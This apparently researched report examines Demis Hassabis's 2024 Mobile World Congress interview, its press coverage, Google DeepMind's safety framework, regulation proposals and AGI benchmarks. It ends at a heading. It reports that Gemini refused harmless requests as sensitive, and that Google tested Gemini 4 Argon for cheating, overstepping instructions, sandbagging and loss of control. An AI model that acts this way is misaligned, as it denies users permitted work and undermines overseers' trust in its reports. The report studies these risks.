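# Demis Hassabis in conversation with Steven Levy at Mobile World Congress 2024

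## The conversation and the record of it

On 26 February 2024 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, gave a half-hour public interview to the technology journalist Steven Levy at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. The congress is the mobile phone industry's annual trade show, run by the GSMA, which represents mobile network operators. Phone makers, equipment suppliers, ministers and regulators attend it. GSMA (2024) counted more than 101,000 visitors that year, along with some 2,600 journalists and industry analysts.

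Hassabis is a British computer scientist and former video game designer. In 2024 people outside the field knew him mainly for AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go. His other well-known project, AlphaFold, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its genetic sequence and earned him a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry later that year. Levy writes for Wired and has written eight books about the technology industry.

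Hassabis and Levy spoke on the main stage at 15:15 on the first day. On MWC Barcelona's session page, the keynote is titled "Our AI Future" and the conversation itself "A New Era of Intelligence". The organisers also gave the second title to a keynote two days later about network operators and quantum computing, according to MWC Barcelona's list of highlights, so a search for it can turn up the wrong session. The session page said the two would discuss the state of the AI industry, responsible deployment, Google's new model Gemini, and what AI might do for energy, climate change and drug discovery.

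### DeepMind, Google and OpenAI before the talk

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He described the mission to Fortune in 2026 as "solving intelligence" and then using it to solve everything else. In Barcelona, according to AI Business' *Google DeepMind CEO on AGI, OpenAI and Beyond*, he defined AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task that humans can. He took humans as the reference point because the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, had used a stricter definition, a machine that understands the world at least as well as a human and is aware of what it says and does. Hassabis's definition leaves out awareness and concerns performance, which outsiders can test.

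Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to Fortune, Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Meta. Streaming Media's *AI Has Telcos Thinking About the Future of Networks* says Google paid $500 million but doesn't cite a source. DeepMind kept its name and its London base, and over the next nine years it became famous more for its research, especially AlphaGo and AlphaFold, than for products Google's customers could buy.

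Google had a second AI laboratory of similar standing, the Brain team in Google Research. Researchers there helped to invent the transformer, the design behind almost every large language model. A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and follow instructions. In April 2023 Google merged the two laboratories and put Hassabis in charge. In the announcement, *Google DeepMind*, he and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that a single team with Google's computing power would make much faster progress. Pichai said its first big project would be a series of "powerful, multimodal AI models", which handle images or sound as well as text. These became Gemini, a name Google also uses for the chatbot that runs on them, which it had called Bard until February 2024. A year after the merger, Pichai wrote in Google's *Building for our AI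 future* that the merger had "helped accelerate our Gemini models".

Google rushed the merger in large part because of OpenAI, though the announcement did not mention the company. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red", according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. When Hassabis spoke in early 2024, Google was still trying to catch up. It had just paused Gemini's generation of images of people, a feature that "missed the mark", according to Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. On the day of the talk, Google's parent company Alphabet reportedly lost $90 billion in market value, according to Chiang (2024), in *Discover new drugs in months, not years, with AI*. Big Technology's *Can Demis Hassabis Save Google?*, a profile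 published a month later, described his job as turning research breakthroughs into better products for a $1.8 trillion company without killing its search advertising.

### What they talked about

Hassabis conceded that Google had applied a well-meant image feature too bluntly, and he expected it to return within weeks. He said that AGI was arriving gradually and discussed how to keep "bad actors" from misusing AI. Much of the conversation was about science: AlphaFold, faster drug discovery, new materials, weather prediction and mathematics. He also wondered whether the phone would remain the right device for an AI assistant.

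Hassabis was most candid about how Google lost its lead. He said that most of the decade's major AI innovations came from Google's laboratories, and that OpenAI took them, applied a "hacker mentality" and scaled them up, which means using more computing power and data with much the same method. Google had thought that such systems needed to be "100 times more accurate" before release, but millions of people found ChatGPT useful despite its factual errors. That "precipitated a change" in Google's outlook, Hassabis said. AI Business adds that the change led to the merger of Brain and DeepMind, but this is the reporter's statement, not a quotation.

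### The recording and the reports

The best evidence for all of this is the GSMA's 32-minute video, *MWC24 Keynote 3 Our AI Future*. The GSMA's page for it has no transcript or captions, and neither Levy nor Wired seems to have published an account of the conversation, so any quotation not taken from the video comes from a reporter's account.

AI Business has the fullest report, followed by Chiang's article, written the following week for the public-sector magazine GovInsider. Mobile World Live, the GSMA's own news service, mostly paraphrases and quotes only fragments. The two news agency reports, Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) and Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024), lead with the image tool's return. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few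 weeks’* (2024) also covers the tool. Streaming Media uses a couple of Hassabis's remarks in a longer piece about telephone companies.

Some apparent corroboration is only copying. Gizmodo's *Google will relaunch Gemini in a few weeks after its racial controversy* (2024) takes its quotation from Reuters. Carroll, in *Google AI expert tackles inappropriate images and bad actors*, is the Mobile World Live report again, this time with a byline. With the copies set aside, the main remarks rest on these sources:

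| Remark | Quoted by | Only paraphrased by |
|---|---|---|
| Google applied the image feature "too bluntly" | Mobile World Live, Chiang, Mobile Marketing Magazine | |
| The image feature will return within weeks | Bloomberg, Reuters (through Gizmodo), Mobile Marketing Magazine, Mobile World Live | Chiang |
| Drug discovery could shrink from ten years to months | AI Business, Mobile World Live | Chiang |
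| Millions of people found value in ChatGPT | AI Business, Mobile World Live | |
| The phone may not be the "perfect form factor" | AI Business, Chiang, Streaming Media | Mobile World Live |
| AGI is a gradual process | AI Business | |
| OpenAI's "hacker mentality"; new abilities from scaling alone | AI Business | |
| DeepMind had an ethics charter from its founding | Chiang | |
| AI may form its own conjectures in a decade or more | Chiang | |
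| The definition of AGI | | AI Business |
| AI-designed drugs will reach clinics in a couple of years | | AI Business |

Reporters quoting the same remark rarely print the same words. In Bloomberg, Hassabis calls AI "a field we're all grappling with", but in Chiang's version he is talking about the errors, which "as a field, we're all grappling with". The promise about the image tool exists in at least three wordings. Most of these differences are harmless, but one affects how late Google turned out to be. Bloomberg reported a return in the "next couple of weeks" and Reuters in the next few weeks, while Mobile Marketing Magazine, whose quotation is the longest, has him saying both: "the next couple of weeks, a few weeks".

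Paraphrase can take a claim further from what was said. AI Business quotes Hassabis as saying "I hope" that drug discovery will shrink to months. Mobile World Live writes that the advances "could ultimately" contribute to this, and Chiang writes that it could happen "soon". Someone who read only Chiang's version would mistake a hope with no date for a near-term forecast. Her quotation about misuse also needs care, because she inserted the phrase that names the worry, "bad actors utilising AI", in square brackets.

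Among these reports, only AI Business has anything substantial about AGI or OpenAI. Its quotations are fairly trustworthy, since those on drugs and on the phone closely match the ones in other outlets, although the article's summary misspells Hassabis's first name as "Denis". Its paraphrases are less reliable. For example, the article says, without quoting him directly, that AI-designed drugs "will hit clinics" in the next couple of years. Hassabis may have meant that the drugs would enter clinical trials or that doctors would prescribe them, and those usually happen years apart.

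Two errors in the record of the talk attribute false claims to Hassabis. In the first, Chiang writes that AlphaFold had predicted the structures of "the 200 proteins known to science", a job that might otherwise have taken a billion years. The article dropped the word "million". The organisers' quotation from the talk, in MWC Barcelona's *MWC keynote speaker, Demis Hassabis wins Nobel Prize*, gives the figure as 200 million. Hassabis also allows five years of laboratory work for each protein there, so 200 million proteins would take a billion years, while 200 would take only 1,000.

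Near the end of its report, AI Business mentions that DeepMind's dream of AGI "may be coming in a few years". The sentence begins "He said last May" and refers to a remark Hassabis made at a Wall Street Journal event on 2 May 2023, nearly ten months before the Barcelona talk. Bove quotes the remark in full: "I think we could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away." AI Business leaves out the possibility that it could take up to a decade. From the talk itself, it reports the more modest claim that significant advances towards AGI were possible in the next few years if researchers could improve planning, memory and the use of tools.

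### How much a keynote interview can prove

This was a friendly occasion. Google advertised it in a marketing post, *6 Android experiences to see at MWC Barcelona* (Shroff, 2024), as the fifth of six attractions, between a BMW with new messaging features and a racing team that uses Android phones. Levy is an experienced reporter and may well have pressed Hassabis, but none of the reports includes any of his questions. Readers therefore can't tell from the press coverage which remarks Hassabis volunteered and which Levy drew out of him.

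The talk is good evidence of the position the head of Google DeepMind chose to take in public on that date, which can be compared with later statements or conduct, but it is poor evidence of what he privately believed. He was speaking for a listed company in the middle of an embarrassment, to an industry that Google wanted as a partner, so he had reasons to sound calm about Gemini and hopeful about everything else. His concessions deserve somewhat more weight than his forecasts, since admitting that Google misjudged the public went against his interests. But the admission was also partly flattering, because he attributed Google's falling behind to standards of accuracy that were too high.

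Hassabis may be sincere in his forecast about drugs and still be wrong, and his account of OpenAI's rise may be correct even if it is self-serving. Checking whether his claims are true requires evidence from outside the conversation.

### Hassabis's change of role in 2026

Hassabis is no longer chief executive of Google DeepMind, the post he held when he spoke. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the division's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Nobody took over the title of chief executive. Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time to "focus on the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping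 aside* (2026).

The move came while Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, Nolan (2026) reported that day in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Three anonymous DeepMind engineers told Nolan they saw the move as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed that and called the new role an expanded one. The handover may have begun well before August. One of the engineers said that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. Hassabis himself wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while", in a note quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

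When Hassabis made promises about Gemini in Barcelona, he ran the division that had to keep them. Kavukcuoglu has run it since August 2026. But Hassabis is still chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that Alphabet founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, so he remains directly responsible for its part in the medical future he described on stage.

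## Safety and release: what Google's documents and conduct show

Hassabis's promise about Gemini's pictures of people is the easiest of his statements in Barcelona to check, because Google published its own diagnosis of the fault and later announced that the feature was back.

### The image failure

Google added image generation to the Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures, including the "racially diverse Nazis" mentioned in the news story *Google Gemini will let you create AI-generated people again*. Critics accused Google of "erasing" white people, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator Is Coming to Gemini* (2024). Google switched off Gemini's images of people in the week before the talk, and Pichai called the failures "completely unacceptable".

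On 23 February Raghavan, the senior vice president who led Google Search, explained what had gone wrong with Gemini's image feature, which ran on a separate model called Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known failings of image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. It also wanted the feature to show a range of people, which is a sensible default when a request leaves ethnicity open, as with football players or a person walking a dog. But the tuning failed to allow for requests that specify ethnicity, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or imply it through a particular historical setting, so Gemini varied ethnicity in those cases too. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests as sensitive, but Raghavan did not explain how this fault developed.

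Hassabis's explanation on stage matches the part of Raghavan's account about variety. He said Google serves "200-plus countries" and can't know a user's background, so it wants to show "a very universal range of possibilities", but it had applied this well-intended feature "too bluntly". He doesn't discuss the refusals in any of the reports. He also called the errors one of the "nuances" of advanced AI, which Bloomberg connected with the difficulty of launching a system that handles both text and images. That fits less well with Raghavan's account, because Raghavan traced the fault to how Google had tuned one product and stressed that this product was separate from the company's underlying models. By describing the problem as one the whole field was grappling with, Hassabis spread the responsibility for a choice Google had made.

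Raghavan promised "extensive testing" but gave no date for the feature's return. Three days later, Hassabis said he hoped to have it back in "the next couple of weeks, a few weeks", in Mobile Marketing Magazine's version of the quote. Google announced its return in *New in Gemini*. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the news to 28 August, just over 26 weeks after the talk.

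Even then, Google offered images of people only to paying subscribers and business customers, in English, as an "early access" version. In October, free users still had to subscribe to make such images, according to PhoneArena's *All Gemini users around the world get access to Imagen 3* (2024), although PetaPixel had expected them to get access within days. Google began letting free users in the United States make images of people in February 2025, according to Ryan (2025), a year after Hassabis spoke.

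Google did not say why the repair took so long. It had replaced Imagen 2 with a new model, Imagen 3, improved its test sets, and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke bad output from a system. The new version would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children. In Barcelona Hassabis had spoken of taking the feature offline "while we fix that", which suggests a smaller job. Perhaps he underestimated the work, or perhaps Google raised its requirements after he spoke. Either way, his forecast about his own division's product was badly wrong.

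### How accurate a system must be before release

Hassabis told Levy that Google had once wanted chatbots to be "100 times more accurate" before release. He wasn't inventing an excuse for losing the lead, because he had already urged caution a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, telling a TIME reporter, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

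The image failure only partly supports the old standard. Google had worried about hallucinations, the false statements that a language model produces because it has learned to write plausible text, but Gemini's pictures went wrong because Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people. A far more accurate image model with the same tuning could have drawn the same soldiers more convincingly. The needless refusals came from too much caution.

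Google's staff would probably have caught both faults by testing a few dozen historical requests and some harmless ones that mentioned race. Google announced better test sets in August, which suggests that the earlier ones had gaps. The episode is a good argument for testing a product's obvious uses before launch, which is much easier than improving accuracy a hundredfold.

The Gemini episode also shows a limit to the lesson Hassabis drew from ChatGPT, that the public will use flawed systems. People tolerated ChatGPT's mistakes because they found it useful and nobody had intended the mistakes. Many of Gemini's critics thought its mistakes reflected a political decision, and being useful did not address that objection. Google also had more to lose than OpenAI. Raghavan advised readers to rely on Google Search for current events and "hot-button topics", because Gemini would make mistakes.

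### Misuse and the AI Principles

Hassabis said in Barcelona that DeepMind had worried about misuse from the beginning and had "an ethics charter since our founding", which "eventually became the Google AI Principles" (Chiang has the full quotation).

There is good evidence that Hassabis was worried early. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he obtained a pledge that Google would never use DeepMind's technology for military or weapons purposes, according to Perrigo. That pledge restricted Google itself, whereas the "bad actors" he described on stage were outsiders who might get hold of the technology.

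Hassabis's account of how the AI Principles came about is incomplete. Google published them in June 2018, after employees protested against its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The Principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. DeepMind's charter may have influenced the wording, but the protest explains the timing and probably the prominence of weapons.

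Eadicicco and Stewart noted in *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* that in February 2025 Google deleted the pledge on weapons and surveillance. By then, according to Perrigo, Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the US and Israeli militaries. Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to get the computing power he needed to build AGI.

Hassabis said no, arguing that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win, and that Google therefore had to work with governments. He said a refusal by Google mattered less now that capable open models such as DeepSeek and Llama were available to everyone. Google would concentrate on areas where it had something special to offer, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and he thought it had a "moral duty" to help there. "Nothing's changed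 about our principles," he added, saying that Google still required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its harms and respected international law and human rights.

The argument about geopolitics is serious, and a person can change his mind about weapons in good faith. But Google now weighs each case itself, whereas the old rule made it refuse a whole class of work whatever the benefits. Cyber defence did not require the change, since the 2018 text already allowed Google to work with armed forces on cybersecurity. The argument about open models is weakest for Google's best systems, which Hassabis himself says are better than the free ones.

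Hassabis has been consistent about misuse by outsiders. In 2025 he gave CNN, Axios and TIME much the same warning as in Barcelona, that the field must keep powerful systems from bad actors while leaving them open to everyone else. He told Perrigo that bad actors could be anyone from individuals to "rogue nations", and called the problem "a really hard conundrum". He gave equal weight to the danger that people might lose control of autonomous systems, which the reports of the 2024 talk don't mention.

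### The Frontier Safety Framework

Less than three months after the talk, Google DeepMind published the Frontier Safety Framework, a procedure for dealing with both dangers. The first version came out on 17 May 2024, and the company has revised it three times, most recently on 17 April 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*.

The framework depends on Critical Capability Levels, which describe capabilities a model might develop that could lead to severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google tests its models for early signs that they are approaching a level. For misuse, its staff imagine a particular attacker and estimate how much more damage that attacker could do with the model's help. In cybersecurity, for example, they estimate how far the model would cut the cost of a major attack, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. If a model reaches a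 level, Google must add safeguards against misuse and tighter security. Before Google releases the model widely, an internal body must also approve a structured written argument, called a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas.

The original framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Google added harmful manipulation in September 2025. In April 2026 it introduced another set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some of these areas.

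In Barcelona, Hassabis wanted governments and civil society to help decide what values AI systems should have. Google DeepMind wrote similarly, when it released version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, that the choice of thresholds would need "the input of broader society, including governments", but the framework's procedure gives them little power. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the latest version an improvement but called its governance section "thin" and objected that Google still relies on its own judgement "with limited external accountability".

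Google released Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026 and gave it to cybersecurity defenders first, as Riley (2026) reported on 30 September in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. Defenders can use a head start to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. This is a practical answer to Hassabis's recurring question of how to favour good actors over bad ones. It is also better evidence than a statement of principle, because Google held back a finished product from other customers. It doesn't show that Google did so because of the framework, since a company might also stage a release to limit its liability or to please a government.

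Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses four risks from the model: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; and loss of control. Outside testers took part in several of these assessments. Google also looked for signs that Argon cheats at its tasks, oversteps its instructions or deliberately underperforms in tests. Google concluded that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, although it was automating some parts of the work.

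### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's critics

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, free for anyone to use, with no information about safety testing, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. In Seoul in May 2024, Google had promised to disclose what its models could do and how it assessed their risks, and it had made similar promises to the US government. A Google spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that a model card, the standard summary of a model's abilities, limits and tests, was "forthcoming". A week later it had not appeared, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental".

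Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reported that the card was six pages long when it came out and that an AI governance expert called its account of the safety tests "meager". In August a group of British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They also complained that the company would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

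Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It told Fortune that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks" and that the UK institute and other outsiders had checked this one (*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). This answered the lawmakers' question about the institute, but not their main complaint that Google had released a model to the public before publishing the results. Testing a model well doesn't excuse reporting the results late. Calling the model "experimental" is a poor defence too, because a bad actor can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

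Google has since reported in much more detail. In November 2025 it published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro under the framework, and its report on Argon is more than ninety pages long. The criticism may have helped, although Google hasn't said so.

Even a long report can leave out how test results led to a decision, which is what an outsider would most like to know. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi's study of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns that readers get "only partial traceability to the decision record" when the steps from test result to safety claim are unclear. *DeepMind safety case review* praises one of the company's safety cases as unusually explicit about its reasoning, but recommends that such documents state which decision they are meant to support.

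The charter, the Principles and the framework prove that Hassabis's company made commitments, and roughly when. The lawmakers could accuse Google of breaking its word only because it had made commitments in public. But none of these documents proves that a commitment ever changed a decision. To prove that, Google would have to describe a model that it delayed, altered or cancelled because of a test under the framework, and say what it would otherwise have done.

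### Hassabis on regulation

An outside body with access to the models could check some of this, and Hassabis has since proposed one. In Barcelona he said only that society should discuss the matter. A year later, at an international AI summit in Paris, he said that rules have "to be international" but had no specific plan to achieve this, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. The United States and Britain refused to sign that summit's statement on safety.

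By the spring of 2026 he was more worried about competition between companies. In a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he compared the leading laboratories to players in a prisoners' dilemma, where each does better by not cooperating even though all would gain if they cooperated. A company that takes longer to make its model safe falls behind one that does not. He thought the answer had to include "some form of government involvement", but that ordinary regulation was too slow and a rule written two years earlier would almost certainly be wrong. He wanted "smart regulation" that could change quickly, with advice from the leading laboratories.

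Hassabis set out a plan on 14 July in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The United States would set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the brokerage industry pays for FINRA and a federal agency supervises it. The AI body would use a regularly updated set of benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier". It would test those models for dangerous abilities, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was at stake. Hassabis wrote that AI companies would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power.

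Companies would submit new models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. If the tests revealed serious dangers, the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of the year. He also wanted frontier laboratories to publish model cards with technical details, which Google had been late to do for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

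Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Their support would make the body easier to create, but it may also mean they didn't expect the body to hurt them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred a federal agency that could block a dangerous model from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Altman himself proposed an international forum led by the United States.

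The disagreement with Amodei exposes the main weakness of the plan. If the laboratories are in a prisoners' dilemma, a voluntary review will fail just when it is most needed, because a company that skips it gains up to 30 days on its rivals. Hassabis allowed for this by suggesting that the review could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States. A voluntary review can start sooner, since companies can agree to tests without waiting for a law.

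In October he told The Wall Street Journal that wrong regulation is worse than none, and that laws passed before people understand the technology will almost inevitably be wrong. This comes from a Chinese report of the interview by 澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), so his exact English words are uncertain. The remark is close to what he said at Stanford, and his standards body was meant to avoid fixed rules, so it is less of a retreat from July than it sounds. But it makes the move from voluntary to compulsory review harder to justify. Hassabis said at Stanford that leading scientists could not yet agree on a short list of the checks AI needs. A government that waited for them to agree might wait until after AGI had arrived.

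## The path to AGI: what research and benchmarks show

How long governments have depends on how AGI arrives and how anyone would recognise it. According to AI Business, Hassabis said in Barcelona that AGI looked like "a more gradual process rather than a step function" (a graph that stays flat and then jumps). He used the human brain as his yardstick and called for innovations in planning, memory and the use of tools. He thought AGI might be obvious when it came, but that if it wasn't, researchers could test a system on "thousands and thousands of tasks that humans do".

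Hassabis's prediction of gradual progress is in some tension with his account of OpenAI, which he said had got "step-changing capability by doing the same thing, just bigger". He said this was very unusual in the history of science, where a leap normally requires a new insight.

### Sudden abilities and smooth progress

Researchers call such surprises emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did clearly better.

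The best example of "the same thing, just bigger" comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the problem and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design but 540 billion parameters.

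Most of the people who wrote that paper worked at Google, and they published it months before ChatGPT came out. Hassabis's colleagues had already documented the effect, though they agreed with him that nobody could predict it. Their evidence also suggests that he gave too little credit to invention, because two new techniques improved results, though only in large models. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step began to help at around 100 billion parameters.

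Some of the suddenness comes from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake spoils it. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.8 will complete the task 11% of the time. At 0.9 it will succeed 35% of the time, and at 0.95, 60%. The same improvement would look gradual if researchers gave credit for each step, because the average score would rise only from 8 to 9 to 9.5 out of 10.

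Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring explains most of the reported jumps. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two such scores. When the researchers instead measured how far GPT-3's sums were from the right answers, the jumps became smooth curves. They also tested the models on many more questions and found that even the small models did slightly better than chance, which a short test had been too coarse to detect.

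Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual gains, but they thought this explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers that a single error can spoil. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too, since a model gets no credit until it gives the correct option the highest probability. When the researchers instead scored the probabilities that Google's LaMDA models gave to each option, the jumps disappeared. A few tasks still show sharp jumps even with partial credit, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists French–English translation and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet among them.

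More recent experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add, varying only the random seed at each size. The seed determines a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. They then tested the models on longer sums than those used in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two distinct groups, those that had learned the skill and those that had not, even when measured with a continuous score. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with model size. Laboratories can rarely afford to train a large model more than once, so they see only one result at each size, and a gradual rise in the chance of success looks like a sudden improvement.

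Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence. They found that each ability appeared abruptly when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. This happened at an unpredictable point in training, though sooner on average in larger models. When the researchers copied that attention pattern into a version of the model saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too. Their models had at most 410 million parameters, far fewer than PaLM, so this explanation may not cover everything that happens in commercial systems.

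Hassabis's two remarks are therefore compatible. A single ability can appear suddenly in one model, but AGI by his definition needs a great many abilities, and if they appear at different times, the total rises fairly smoothly. The best evidence for this comes from the research organisation METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* times human experts on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, along a smooth trend, according to METR (2026).

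This progress is gradual but fast. Doubling every seven months means more than tripling every year, and the phrase Hassabis used on stage, "incrementally more powerful", gives little sense of that speed. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes. When METR published an enlarged set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

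### How anyone would recognise AGI

Hassabis's argument from the brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but it does not make clear what a system must do to qualify. No single person can do nearly everything that humans can, so a system that passed thousands of tasks from every kind of work would surpass any individual. That makes his test stricter than it first sounds.

Hassabis was right that adding tasks makes the result more certain. If researchers test a system on n tasks chosen at random from the things people do, and it never fails, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 0.3% for 1,000 tasks and 0.03% for 10,000.

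But this only works if the tasks are a fair sample of what humans do, and benchmark makers disagree about what to sample. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise tests that choose fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That choice is reasonable for a buyer of expensive models, but it can't show that a model is general. GDPx has only 206 tasks, so a model with a perfect score could still fail about 1.5% of the time in the chosen fields, and the score wouldn't measure its performance in any others.

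Another problem is that Hassabis's test could make gradual progress toward AGI look sudden, because its scoring is all-or-nothing: a system has to pass a threshold on "all of those tasks". If there were 1,000 independent tasks, a system with a 99% chance of passing each would have almost no chance of passing them all. At 99.9% per task, its chance would be 37%, and at 99.99% it would be 90%.

In February 2026 Hassabis proposed a different test, named after Einstein. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, explains that an AI would receive only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and have to work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the photoelectric effect. According to 程, Hassabis regards high scores on today's fixed benchmarks as narrow optimisation and thinks real AGI must be capable of original thought.

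The Einstein test measures originality, which a collection of ordinary tasks could easily miss. But almost every human would fail it, so it is an odd minimum requirement for a system meant to match people in general. A system could also pass it and still be very bad at planning a project. The test would be hard to run, too, because today's models have read about relativity. Researchers would have to train a new model on old texts alone, and if it failed, they wouldn't know whether it lacked originality or had read too little. The test makes more sense as an addition to the thousands of tasks than as a replacement for them.

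The best models of late 2026 would fail the broad test because their abilities are so uneven. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. According to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematical part of the index. It also had the highest overall score, 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable was ahead in software engineering.

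Epoch has also tried models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

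*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. Benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, the article explains, because their makers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test. Both practices make benchmarks an unrepresentative sample of human work. Epoch's tasks aren't representative either, since they come from one small research organisation, but they show that a model can lead the benchmarks and still fall short at an ordinary office job. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

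### Planning, memory and tools

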